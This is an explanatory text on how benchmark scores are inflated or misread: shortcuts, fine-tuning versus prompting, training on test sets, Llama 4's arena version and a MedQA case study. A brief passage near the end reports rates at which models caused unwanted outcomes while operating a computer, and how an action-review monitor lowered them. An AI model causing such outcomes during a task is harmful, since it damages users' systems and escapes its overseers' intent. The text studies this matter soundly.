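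To check whether answer frequencies alone could explain a model's score, the tester compares it with the score of a program that always gives the most common answer. If 70% of a test's answers are "no", a model that has learned only to answer "no" scores 70%. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of seven sizes, ten times each, to recognize whether two questions mean the same thing. Only 10 of the 70 resulting models scored higher than such a program.

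Detecting shortcuts requires a test set designed to make them fail. Suppose a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. In ordinary datasets, sentences that share most of their words often do follow from each other, so a model can score well by comparing words. HANS, a challenge set, contains pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not follow from "The judge thanked the lawyer", although both use the same words. A model that has learned only the shortcut answers "yes" anyway.

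A gain from tuning is evidence of a real skill if it remains on new questions from a different source, with a balanced mix of answers and no shortcut to the right ones. The untuned model has to be tested on the same questions, because otherwise the tester can't tell whether the tuning helped.

### Fine-tuning and prompting on the same model

Like the GPT-3 comparisons, later studies that favoured prompting (also called in-context learning) often compared a large prompted model with a small fine-tuned one. They typically compared GPT-3 with RoBERTa-large, which has 350 million weights, and concluded that prompting worked better on unfamiliar kinds of question.

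Mosbach and colleagues repeated the comparison with both methods on the same models, Meta's OPT family, at sizes from 125 million to 30 billion weights. They gave both methods 16 examples and drew ten different sets of them. The main tasks were MNLI and RTE, which test whether one sentence follows from another, and HANS was the challenge set.

On ordinary test questions, the two methods scored about the same. On HANS, the result depended on the size of the model.

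| Weights | Fine-tuning's lead on HANS, RTE examples | Fine-tuning's lead on HANS, MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 3 points | 1 point |
| 6.7 billion | 12 points | 9 points |
| 13 billion | 11 points | 8 points |
| 30 billion | −2 points | 0 points |

Most of the prompted models did about as well on HANS as always giving the same answer would, so at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning outperformed models that had learned very little. At 30 billion, its lead is gone. The study therefore refutes the claim that fine-tuning inherently generalizes worse, but it gives no reason to expect fine-tuning to outperform prompting on larger models.

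Mosbach and colleagues also show how easily a tester can tune on a challenge set. Fine-tuning produces several saved versions of a model, and the researchers compared two ways of choosing one. Even fairly small models generalized well when the version was chosen by its HANS score, but only the largest did when it was chosen by the ordinary score, as in the table above. Scores also vary by chance between runs. The largest prompted model averaged 61.7% on RTE, but its best run reached 66.8%, so reporting only the best run would add about five points.

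Liu and colleagues found a larger advantage for fine-tuning. They trained a tiny fraction of an 11-billion-parameter model's weights on 20 to 70 examples, the same numbers GPT-3 had received in its prompts, and the tuned model outscored prompted models up to 16 times its size. However, their starting model, T0, had already been fine-tuned on a wide mixture of other tasks. The result shows that their full method, including that earlier training, works well, but not that fine-tuning a given larger model would beat prompting it.

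### How many labels a small model needs

A team with a classification task often has to choose between prompting a large general model and training a small one. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, estimated how many labelled examples the small model needs before it outperforms the large one. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two small models from 2018 and 2019, on growing samples of eight datasets. The general models included GPT-4o-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

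Their summary figure is about 100 labels on average. The table covers the best model of each type. The first number in each cell is the point at which fine-tuning beats the general model on average. The number in brackets is the point at which it does so even after a bad run, meaning that its average minus one standard deviation exceeds the general model's average plus one standard deviation.

| Dataset | Possible answers | Labels needed to beat zero-shot prompting | Labels needed to beat few-shot prompting |
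|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, sentiment | 2 | 350 (900) | 9,000 (20,000) |
| MRPC, equivalent sentences | 2 | 350 (500) | 375 (700) |
| CoLA, grammar | 2 | 350 (700) | 500 (never) |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 2 | 4,250 (6,000) | 5,000 (never) |
| AG News, news topics | 4 | 40 (60) | 300 (800) |
| TREC, question types | 6 | 30 (50) | 250 (600) |
| SNIPS, user requests | 7 | 30 (40) | 50 (never) |
| DBPedia, article topics | 14 | 40 (40) | 50 (100) |

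The number of labels needed varied widely around 100. Fine-tuning overtook zero-shot prompting with fewer than 50 labels on each of the four datasets with more than two possible answers, but needed thousands on BoolQ. To overtake few-shot prompting, it needed a median of about 340 labels across the eight datasets. Allowing for chance typically doubled or tripled the number. On SNIPS, fine-tuning was ahead on average with 50 labels, but the two methods' ranges still overlapped when fine-tuning used all 15,000. Someone who ran each method once could therefore easily have picked the wrong winner.

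Pecher and colleagues developed one prompt on Mistral-7B and used it for every general model, which probably hurt the other models' results. But some general models may have been pretrained on these public datasets, which would have improved their results.

Neither this study nor the one by Mosbach and colleagues includes a model from 2025 or 2026. A break-even point applies only to the general model it was measured against, and a stronger general model raises it. On simple classification, a small fine-tuned model can remain competitive and is much cheaper to run. On harder tasks, we can't tell from these figures whether a few thousand labels would be enough for a fine-tuned model to match a current leading model. Much recent research on training for a benchmark has also moved to reinforcement learning.

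### Training on the training set or on the test set

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers written by others. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025, published at ACL 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked how much researchers can still learn about models trained with reinforcement learning from a test set the models have never seen.

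They took two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion weights. They trained one copy of each on a benchmark's training set and another directly on its test set, then scored both on the test set. The Oracle Performance Gap is the difference between the two scores as a share of the second:

gap = (score after training on the test set − score after training on the training set) ÷ score after training on the test set

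A large gap means that exposure to the test questions gave the model an advantage that the training set could not. The researchers repeated the comparison with supervised fine-tuning, once on bare question-and-answer pairs and once on written reasoning from a stronger model. The table gives the 7-billion-weight model's scores in percent. DeepScaler contains competition mathematics problems, and HeadQA contains questions from Spanish medical exams.

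| Version of the model | MATH | GSM8K | DeepScaler | HeadQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 68.8 | 88.4 | 35.7 | 52.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, training set | 74.0 | 91.7 | 42.4 | 75.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, test set | 74.0 | 91.9 | 42.6 | 75.6 |
| Supervised, training set, answers only | 23.6 | 19.7 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| Supervised, training set, with reasoning | 42.0 | 75.4 | 23.5 | 35.5 |
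| Supervised, test set | 64.2 | 79.0 | 36.8 | 52.2 |

With reinforcement learning, the gap was at most 0.7% in every column. It stayed below 1.6% with another training algorithm, with Llama-3-8B, and on three further benchmarks, including the medical exam questions in MedQA. With supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, it ranged from 4.7% on GSM8K to 36% on DeepScaler. Chen and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks' training and test questions are so alike that a good score on unseen questions no longer shows that a model generalizes.

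The gap may also be small because reinforcement learning is poor at storing answers. It can only reinforce attempts that succeed, so if the model never solves a question, there is nothing to reinforce. Training on the test set would then add little even if the training and test sets were not alike. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) support this view in *Mirage or Method*. They examined several surprising results, such as training on a single example matching training on a whole dataset, and found that many arise only when the pretrained model can already solve the task within a few attempts.

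The HeadQA scores also suggest that training partly brought out abilities the model already had. The untuned 7-billion-weight model scored lower than the untuned 3-billion one (52.2% against 55.0%), so some of its failures probably came from how it answered rather than from a lack of knowledge. Training the larger model on a tenth of the training set raised its score to 72.9%. Benchmark-specific training can therefore add 20 points without adding much medical knowledge.

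Training on the exact questions did help on hard ones. Chen and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH problems at each of five difficulty levels. The copy trained on the hardest level scored 64.0% on those same problems, up from 52.0%. In a related experiment with new problems of the same level, training raised the score only from 50.0% to 52.5%. Chen and colleagues selected the final model differently in the two experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a benchmark can show almost no gap overall and still have a real one on its hardest questions.

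The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is less informative than it looks, because every copy that trained on a training set scored below the untuned model. Training on bare answers probably taught the models to answer without reasoning first, as it did when Cobbe and colleagues trained a small GPT-3 that way. The copy that trained on the test set may have done better partly because a smaller dataset meant less of this harmful training. With batches of 512 questions, GSM8K's test set allows only about 15 weight updates over the whole run, and its training set about 75. On HeadQA, the test-set copies have exactly the same scores as the untuned models at both sizes, which may mean that the training had no effect or that someone copied the wrong numbers.

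### Changing the rules of the problems

Chen and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the gains carry over to different problems. In the first, a language model rewrote MATH problems so that each states a false rule and asks the solver to apply it. For example, a problem might define average speed as time divided by distance and ask for the speed of a car that travels 120 km in 2 hours. The right answer under that rule is 1/60, but the trained model used the usual definition and answered 60. After reinforcement learning, the larger model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on rewritten ones, and the smaller model scored 64.2% and 36.0%.

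Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models recite rules instead of reasoning. The drop is large, and three doctoral students who checked a sample of 50 rewritten problems found about 95% of them solvable. But the researchers did not run the untuned models on the rewritten problems. Those models' scores might have dropped just as far, so the test does not show that training on the benchmark caused the weakness.

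In the other test, the researchers did include the untuned models. They trained each model on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems, then compared it with its untuned version on five sets of 80 problems that were less and less similar to the training data. The larger model's gain fell steadily, from 7.25 points on the most similar set to 5 on the third and −2.5 on the last. The smaller model's gain fell from 2.25 to −3.75. The decline is convincing because it appears in both models. The claim that training did harm on the most distant problems is weaker, because the larger model's 2.5-point loss on 80 problems amounts to two questions.

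When a model has been trained on a benchmark's training set, its score is a good estimate of how well it handles questions of the same kind. If the model it is compared with had no such training, a lead of a few points may come entirely from that training.

### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 set a record on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. According to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a report by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, o3 scored 75.7% on 100 non-public tasks. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had reached 5%.

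ARC Prize labelled o3 "tuned" because OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. This was legitimate, since a public training set exists for that purpose, and ARC Prize disclosed the training in its announcement. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so it could not say how much of the gain the training caused.

The number of samples per task also differed. Increasing it from six to 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computation, raised o3's score from 75.7% to 87.5%.

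OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort on the same 100 tasks. At medium effort, the model returned no answer to seven tasks, which counted as wrong. At high effort, it answered only 37 tasks, too few for a fair score.

The drop from 75.7% to 53% reflects other changes besides the tuning. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI, but also that this was a different model, had less computation available, could process images, and had further training for chat and other products. The released model's training data also probably included some of the public puzzles, so the benchmark probably influenced its score too. To isolate the effect of the tuning, OpenAI would have to train the December model again without the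 ARC-AGI puzzles and test it with six samples per task.

The released model's 53% is still far above GPT-4o's 5%, so direct training on the puzzles is unlikely to explain most of o3's improvement. But customers who expected the announced score got a model that did much worse.

### Llama 4 on the chatbot arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website run by LMArena, has no training set or fixed questions. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the answer they prefer. A statistical method turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A developer can still tune for it by training on the kinds of prompts visitors write and the kinds of answers they like.

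When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, but it offered a different version for download. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the rating, in which the experimental model consistently wrote longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025).

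The downloadable version then entered the arena and ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. TechEdt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* includes a user's post placing it 32nd. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted to the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

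### Choosing among private versions

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million arena votes on 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that Meta had tested 27 private model versions in the month before the Llama 4 release. Developers did not have to publish every version's results. If a developer tests many equally good versions and publishes only the best rating, luck raises that rating, just as it does when a researcher keeps the best of eight runs on a test set.

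They also measured how much a model gains from training on data that resembles the test. When they raised the share of arena conversations in a model's fine-tuning data from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions taken from the arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Large developers have more of this data because their models appear in more votes. The study estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the arena and began the study after noticing that its own model appeared less often than others.

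LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Its main points and their force are as follows:

- **The advantage from private testing is small.** LMArena estimates it at about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new votes arrive. It says that a much larger figure in the study comes from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning about 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal rival, so if the estimate is right, luck alone could not have lifted Maverick from the middle of the ranking to the top.
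- **Every developer can test privately.** LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that it helped Cohere test nine models before release in early 2025. This answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of unequal use, since LMArena agrees that larger laboratories submit more models.
- **ArenaHard is not the arena.** It has 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge instead of human voters. The objection is correct, so the doubled win rate does not predict a model's arena rating. It is still good evidence that training on look-alike data can greatly raise a score on a similar test.
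- **Open models get a fair share of the votes.** LMArena puts their share at 40.9%, against the 8.8% that it attributes to the study. The figures mostly differ in what they count. The study's small figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding those with downloadable weights brings its total to 38.6%.

LMArena also argued that any substantial rise in a rating must come from a better model. The Maverick case is a counterexample, at least if "better" means better for purposes other than winning arena votes. The experimental version pleased voters more, but its advertised rating was a poor guide to the model users could download. LMArena promised that if a developer tests more than ten versions at once, it will mark the released model's rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive after the release. This would remove most of the luck from choosing among versions, but a model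 trained on arena data would keep any advantage from that training, because the new voters are likely to have the same tastes as the old ones.

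## A worked case: prompting a general model against tuning a medical one

MedQA is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best treatment. The usual test set has 1,273 questions with four options each, so one percentage point is about 13 questions. Systems that combined examples, written reasoning, voting and fine-tuning in different ways raised the best score from 67.6% in 2022 to 96.0% in 2024.

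| System | Date | Solved questions used | Written reasoning | Model calls per question | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM | December 2022 | a few, in the prompt | yes | 11 | 67.6% |
| GPT-4, five-shot | March 2023 | 5 random ones, in the prompt | no | 1 | 81.4% |
| Med-PaLM 2 | May 2023 | 10,178, by fine-tuning | yes | up to 44 | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt | November 2023 | 5 per test question, retrieved from the training set | yes | 5 | 90.2% |
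| o1-preview, zero-shot | 2024 | none in the prompt | yes, built in | 1 | 96.0% |

Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2 are Google models, and the others are OpenAI models that Microsoft researchers tested. Medprompt's developers saw its lead over Med-PaLM 2 as evidence that good prompts can bring out specialist skill in a general model without specialist training.

### How Google tuned and prompted Med-PaLM 2

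Flan-PaLM had general training in following instructions but no special medical training. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) reports that it scored 60.3% on MedQA with one answer per question and 67.6% with majority voting, so voting accounts for more than seven points of the first record in the table.

In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) built Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning a stronger general model, PaLM 2, on medical data. MedQA's 10,178 training questions made up 37.5% of the mixture, and 182,822 questions from MedMCQA, a benchmark built from Indian medical entrance exams, made up another 37.5%. Each MedQA question therefore had about 18 times as much weight as each MedMCQA question. The last quarter consisted of only 64 long answers to consumers' health questions. The team chose these proportions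 by experiment.

They also developed a prompting method called ensemble refinement:

1. The model writes 11 answers to the question, each with its reasoning.
2. The model receives the question again, together with all 11 answers, and writes a refined answer. It does this 33 times.
3. A program submits the most common of the 33 refined answers.

Ensemble refinement takes 44 model calls per question, or about 56,000 for the whole test. With the same weights, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% with five examples and no written reasoning, 83.7% with reasoning and a vote over 11 answers, and 85.4% with ensemble refinement. The 5.7-point difference between the first and last scores therefore comes from prompting.

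The headline score of 86.5% came from a different version, which Google fine-tuned only on MedQA. The narrower training added 1.1 points, or about 14 questions. This is not the version whose long answers physicians preferred to other physicians' answers on eight of nine criteria. A reader of the abstract alone could easily attribute both results to one model.

Google also reported Med-PaLM 2's best result on each dataset, whichever strategy produced it. On PubMedQA, whose questions ask whether a research abstract supports a claim, ensemble refinement scored 75.0%. The team then tried other prompts on the development set and reached 81.8% with a vote over several answers. On the 272 professional medicine questions in MMLU, the five-shot prompt scored 95.2% and ensemble refinement 92.3%, a difference of eight questions, so the "best" column shows 95.2%. Someone using the model on new questions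 would not know in advance which strategy to pick.

### What GPT-4 scored with a simple prompt

Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, chose the simplest prompts they could. For each question, they drew five solved examples at random from the rest of the test dataset and limited GPT-4's answer to a single token, which had to be an option letter. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with these examples and 78.9% without any. Replacing the random examples with ones clinicians had picked for Google's earlier work raised the score only to 82.3%.

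In the table at the top of this section, Med-PaLM 2 scores 5.1 points higher than five-shot GPT-4. When both models are given five examples and write out no reasoning, GPT-4 leads by 1.7 points, although it had no medical fine-tuning. Med-PaLM 2's advantage in the table therefore came mainly from how Google prompted it, and less from the extra tuning on MedQA alone.

The Microsoft researchers also tested GPT-4-base, a non-public version of GPT-4 from before instruction tuning and safety training. It scored 86.1% with the five-shot prompt, five questions short of Med-PaLM 2's best result. This suggests that a general model can learn a lot of medicine in pretraining alone.

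How much the medical fine-tuning added to PaLM 2 remains unclear, because Google's comparison tables have no row for PaLM 2 without it.

### How Medprompt works

In November 2023, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, set out to find better prompts for GPT-4. Medprompt has a preparation stage, which runs once:

1. A small OpenAI model turns every question in the training set into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists.
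2. GPT-4 writes its reasoning and an answer for each training question.
3. A program compares the answer with the correct one. If they match, it stores the question, its embedding, the reasoning and the answer. If not, it discards the question, because the reasoning is probably unreliable.

Each test question then goes through five more steps:

1. The small model computes the question's embedding.
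2. A program finds the five stored questions with the most similar embeddings and puts them in the prompt, with GPT-4's reasoning and answers.
3. The program shuffles the order of the test question's options.
4. GPT-4 writes its reasoning and picks an option.
5. The program repeats the shuffling and the asking until it has five answers, then submits the most common one.

Shuffling the answer options counteracts GPT-4's slight preference for certain positions. If the model leans towards option A when it is unsure, shuffling can put a different answer there in each run, so the preference spreads its votes over several answers instead of adding them all to the same wrong one.

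Medprompt needs five calls per question instead of 44. It also needs at least one call for each of the 10,178 training questions, but those calls matter less as the system answers more questions. With 20 retrieved examples and 11 votes, it reached 90.6%.

### What each part of Medprompt added

In an ablation study, the researchers added the techniques one at a time and measured the change on MedQA. Written reasoning added 3.4 points, while few-shot examples and voting with shuffled options added 2.2 each.

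The researchers advise readers to treat these figures as approximations because they depend on the order in which the techniques were added, which the researchers chose subjectively, starting with the simpler ones. Voting, for example, can help only when repeated answers differ. GPT-4's one-letter answers would probably differ less than answers that follow long reasoning, so voting might have added less if the researchers had tested it before adding reasoning. A fair division would average each technique's contribution over every possible order, which requires many more runs.

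The value of written reasoning also depended on who wrote it. In the earlier study, asking GPT-4 to think step by step had not helped on official practice questions for the licensing exam. On MedQA, with five fixed examples and a single answer per question, GPT-4 scored 83.8% when clinicians wrote the reasoning in the examples and 86.9% when it wrote the reasoning itself. GPT-4's explanations were longer and had more steps.

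The three gains add up to 7.8 points, but Medprompt's 90.2% is 11.3 points above the zero-shot score that Microsoft had published in March. A change of model may account for part of the remaining 3.5 points. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues mention in *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) that Medprompt originally ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a version from November 2023. The 78.9% and 81.4% came from the original GPT-4, so the 8.8-point gap between five-shot GPT-4 and Medprompt is not purely an effect of prompting.

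### Whether prompting beat tuning

The published scores allow three comparisons between GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA.

| Conditions | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, no written reasoning, one answer | 79.7% | 81.4% | GPT-4 by 1.7 |
| Clinicians' examples with reasoning, 11 votes for Med-PaLM 2 and one answer for GPT-4 | 83.7% | 83.8% | GPT-4 by 0.1 |
| Each developer's headline method | 86.5% | 90.2% | GPT-4 by 3.7 |

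GPT-4 was at least as good as the tuned model from the start, and a single answer from it matched Med-PaLM 2's vote over several answers. Medprompt's lead therefore comes partly from a stronger underlying model. Much of the rest comes from prompts that Microsoft developed for GPT-4 and never tried on Med-PaLM 2, a model outsiders could not use.

Medprompt also uses labelled data. It retrieves its examples from the same MedQA training set that Google used for fine-tuning, and discards GPT-4's reasoning when it leads to a wrong answer. GPT-4's score of 86.9% with five fixed examples and its own reasoning is better evidence for prompting with few labels. That score was level with Med-PaLM 2's best and needed one call per question.

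The results show that a strong general model can match or beat a specialized one without any change to its weights, but not that retrieval is a better use of 10,178 solved questions than fine-tuning. Showing that would require fine-tuning GPT-4 on the questions, or running Medprompt on PaLM 2 and Med-PaLM 2. Nori, Lee and colleagues suggest that tuning and prompting may work well together.

### The held-out questions and the other exams

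To check for the effects of tuning on test questions, Nori, Lee and colleagues randomly set aside 20% of each of nine medical benchmarks and did not look at these questions until they had finished designing Medprompt. Across the nine benchmarks, Medprompt averaged 90.6% on the questions they had worked with and 91.3% on the ones they had set aside. It scored higher on the set-aside questions in six of the nine.

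This is good evidence that they did not fit the prompt to particular test questions. It is not evidence against contamination, because both parts come from the same public datasets, and either could have been in GPT-4's pretraining data. It also does not test unfamiliar kinds of questions.

Google could check Med-PaLM 2 for contamination more directly because it had the pretraining text. Singhal and colleagues found long matching passages for only 12 of the 1,273 MedQA questions. With a looser definition of a match, the number rose to 142, and the model scored 85.9% on those and 85.3% on the rest. Microsoft could only test GPT-4 indirectly, by asking it to reproduce exam questions from memory. It found no sign that the model had memorized official practice exams, but as Nori, King and colleagues point out, this does not prove that the questions were absent from the training data.

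The Medprompt researchers also tested Medprompt on eight datasets from other fields: electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, accounting, law, psychology and two sets of nursing questions. It beat a zero-shot prompt by 7.3 points on average, compared with 7.1 on the medical benchmarks, so its gains are not specific to medical questions. But all eight datasets are multiple-choice exams, and the method needs solved questions to retrieve from, so the result gives little indication of how it would do on open-ended work. The researchers also had no tuned specialist models in these fields to compare it with.

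### Google's reply with Med-Gemini

Google retook the record in spring 2024 with Med-Gemini, a version of Gemini 1.0 Ultra with medical fine-tuning. Saab, Tu and colleagues describe the method in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024). They had the model write reasoning for the MedQA training questions, with and without web search results, and threw out any that led to a wrong answer. Medprompt filters GPT-4's reasoning in the same way, but Google used the remaining reasoning to update the model's weights instead of putting it in prompts. The team repeated the cycle until scores stopped improving, and credits this process with a gain of 3.2 points.

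At test time, Med-Gemini wrote several answers to each question. If they disagreed too much, it wrote three search queries, added the results to its prompt and answered again. Over four rounds, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 91.1%. It beat the standard Medprompt by 0.9 points and the larger version by 0.5 points, or about six questions. Medprompt had no web search. Google's announcement, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024), gives the improvement as 4.6 points because it compares the model with Med-PaLM 2.

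Saab and colleagues also had at least three US physicians review each test question. They judged about 7.4% of the questions unfit for testing, because information was missing, the official answer was probably wrong, or several answers were defensible. Leaving these out raised Med-Gemini's score to 91.8%. With this many flawed questions, small differences near the top of the ranking are weak evidence of differences in medical skill.

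### o1-preview and the 2024 Japanese exam

OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model released in September 2024, made most of Medprompt's techniques unnecessary. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues gave it the plain question with no examples, and it scored 96.0%, 5.8 points above GPT-4 with Medprompt.

They then tested Medprompt's ingredients on it separately:

- **Examples.** Five-shot prompting clearly lowered the MedQA score, and across the other benchmarks its effect was neutral or negative on average. The researchers suggest that the examples confused the model. OpenAI hides o1-preview's reasoning, so they could not see what had changed.
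- **Voting.** A majority vote over answers with shuffled options improved the score on every benchmark.
- **Instructions.** A longer description of the task helped slightly. Telling the model to take its time made it use more reasoning tokens and usually raised its accuracy, compared with a prompt that asked for a quick answer in an emergency.

A five-shot prompt, which raised GPT-4's score, would therefore understate what o1-preview can do. Giving both models the same five examples would look fair but put the newer model at a disadvantage.

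Higher accuracy also cost much more. Answering all 1,273 questions cost about $5 with GPT-4o and a few examples, for 88% accuracy. It cost about $50 with GPT-4o and Medprompt, for 92%, and about $500 with a five-way vote by o1-preview, for 96%.

A score of 96% on a test with 7.4% flawed questions does not by itself show whether the model memorized answers. At least 3.4 points must have come from questions that the physicians had rejected, but a model can often answer a question with a missing figure from the rest of the text. GPT-4 without image input still correctly answered 70% to 80% of the official practice questions that referred to an image.

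For a cleaner test, the researchers used Japan's national medical licensing exam from February 2024, held after o1-preview's training data cutoff. They removed questions with images or several right answers and gave the remaining 275 to the models in Japanese.

| Model and prompt | Japanese exam | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, five-shot | 87.3% | 81.4% (original GPT-4) |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 92.7% | 84.4% |
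| GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt | 92.7% | 90.2% |
| o1-preview, zero-shot | 98.2% | 96.0% |

o1-preview got about five questions wrong, and the models behind it about 20 or more. It cannot have memorized these questions, so its lead on MedQA is unlikely to be mainly a product of contamination. The model may still have seen earlier Japanese exams, which probably covered similar ground. The test also changes the picture for prompting. Medprompt's advantage over a five-shot prompt was 5.4 points here, compared with 8.8 on MedQA, and GPT-4o matched it with no examples at all. One possible reason for the smaller gain is that the MedQA comparison also includes a change of model version.

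### General and medical models in 2025 and 2026

The top MedQA scores have hardly changed since o1-preview. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 95.84%, which is 4.80 points above GPT-4o. This implies a GPT-4o score of about 91%, but Microsoft had measured 84.4% with a zero-shot prompt. GPT-5's improvement is therefore about five points over the first baseline and more than eleven over the second.

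*MedPRMBench* (2026) reports lower scores for leading models because it required them to answer with only a letter. GPT-5.4 scored 92.07% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87.43%. Three medical models with 8 billion parameters scored between 61.19% and 70.78%, while the general Qwen3-8B scored 74.23%. The researchers caution that the letter-only rule penalizes models tuned to explain their answers, so the ranking is weak evidence against medical fine-tuning.

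*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), which used a single prompt for all models, gives a more favourable picture of medical tuning. It tested 14 models in September 2026, none of them from the Claude or Gemini families. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, both general models, tied for first on MedQA with 94.7%. Google's medically tuned MedGemma 27B scored 92.0%, level with the general Qwen 3.5 9B at 91.9%, which has a third as many weights but came out ten months later. The smallest model, MedGemma 4B, scored 85.6%, well ahead of the general Llama 3.1 8B at 67.5%. Medical tuning can thus make a small model competitive, but a newer general model can be competitive without it.

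These comparisons are between different models, so they cannot isolate the effect of tuning. *Tug of Watts* (2026) compares models with their own fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's average over several medical benchmarks from 74.73% to 81.03%. The tuned model scored 72.27% on MedQA, which is lower than the smaller, untuned Qwen3-8B's score in *MedPRMBench*, but the two test setups differ.

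Nananukul and Kejriwal also removed the answer options and had another model judge the free-text answers. The average score of 12 models across MedQA and two similar benchmarks fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two MedGemma models lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points, and the researchers suggest that medical tuning makes models rely more on the options. Those losses were only slightly larger than the next largest, 36.8 points, and on one of the benchmarks MedGemma 4B's loss was about average.

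*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution about tuned models. It introduces MR-Bench, a set of clinical tasks that include choosing procedures and filling in missing medications. Several medically tuned models, including MedGemma 4B, scored higher on MedQA but lower on MR-Bench than the general models they were built from. GPT-5 scored highest on MR-Bench, at 64.1%.

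## Choosing between one common setup and each model's best setup

In the medical comparison, GPT-4 led Med-PaLM 2 by 1.7 points when both models got the same simple prompt, and by 3.7 points when each developer used its preferred method. Both margins are correct. A tester has to decide whether to give every model the same setup, the best setup anyone has found for that model, or the default setup an ordinary user would have, and this choice can reverse a ranking.

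Independent testers mostly use a common setup. Stanford's HELM uses one for question-answering benchmarks, and ARC Prize uses one with its standard test software. If only the model changes, differences in wording, budget or prompting skill can't explain a gap between two scores, and anyone can repeat the test. But a tester may mistake a poor fit between a model and the shared setup for a lack of ability.

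Developers more often look for each model's best setup. According to *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, Meta reports the higher of two scores for each rival, the one its developer published and the one Meta obtained itself, and sets every model to its highest reasoning effort. On coding and agent benchmarks, it relies mainly on the developers' own figures. According to *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google DeepMind takes rivals' scores from their developers by default, at the maximum reasoning setting where one is available. The argument for using each model's best setup is that people adapt their prompts to the model they use, so a model's trouble with one tester's phrasing tells them little. But the score then also reflects the skill and labour of whoever adapted the prompts.

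A default setup predicts what customers will get, including the effect of safeguards. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports how often models caused unwanted outcomes while operating a computer. In a generic harness with none of the protections in OpenAI's products, the rate was 2.4% for Astra and 22.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. With Auto-review, a check on the model's actions that OpenAI normally provides, the rates were 1.8% and 4.3%. For customers who have the check, the gap between the models is therefore 2.5 points rather than 19.6.

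This rule is weak because there is no single ordinary user. Someone using ChatGPT and a company calling the same model from its own software have different instructions, tools and limits, and developers change the defaults. Launch tables seldom follow the rule. OpenAI ran its models in a research environment or through its API, and warns that the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, while Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive safety settings, scored 60.9%.

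### HELM's common prompt for MMLU

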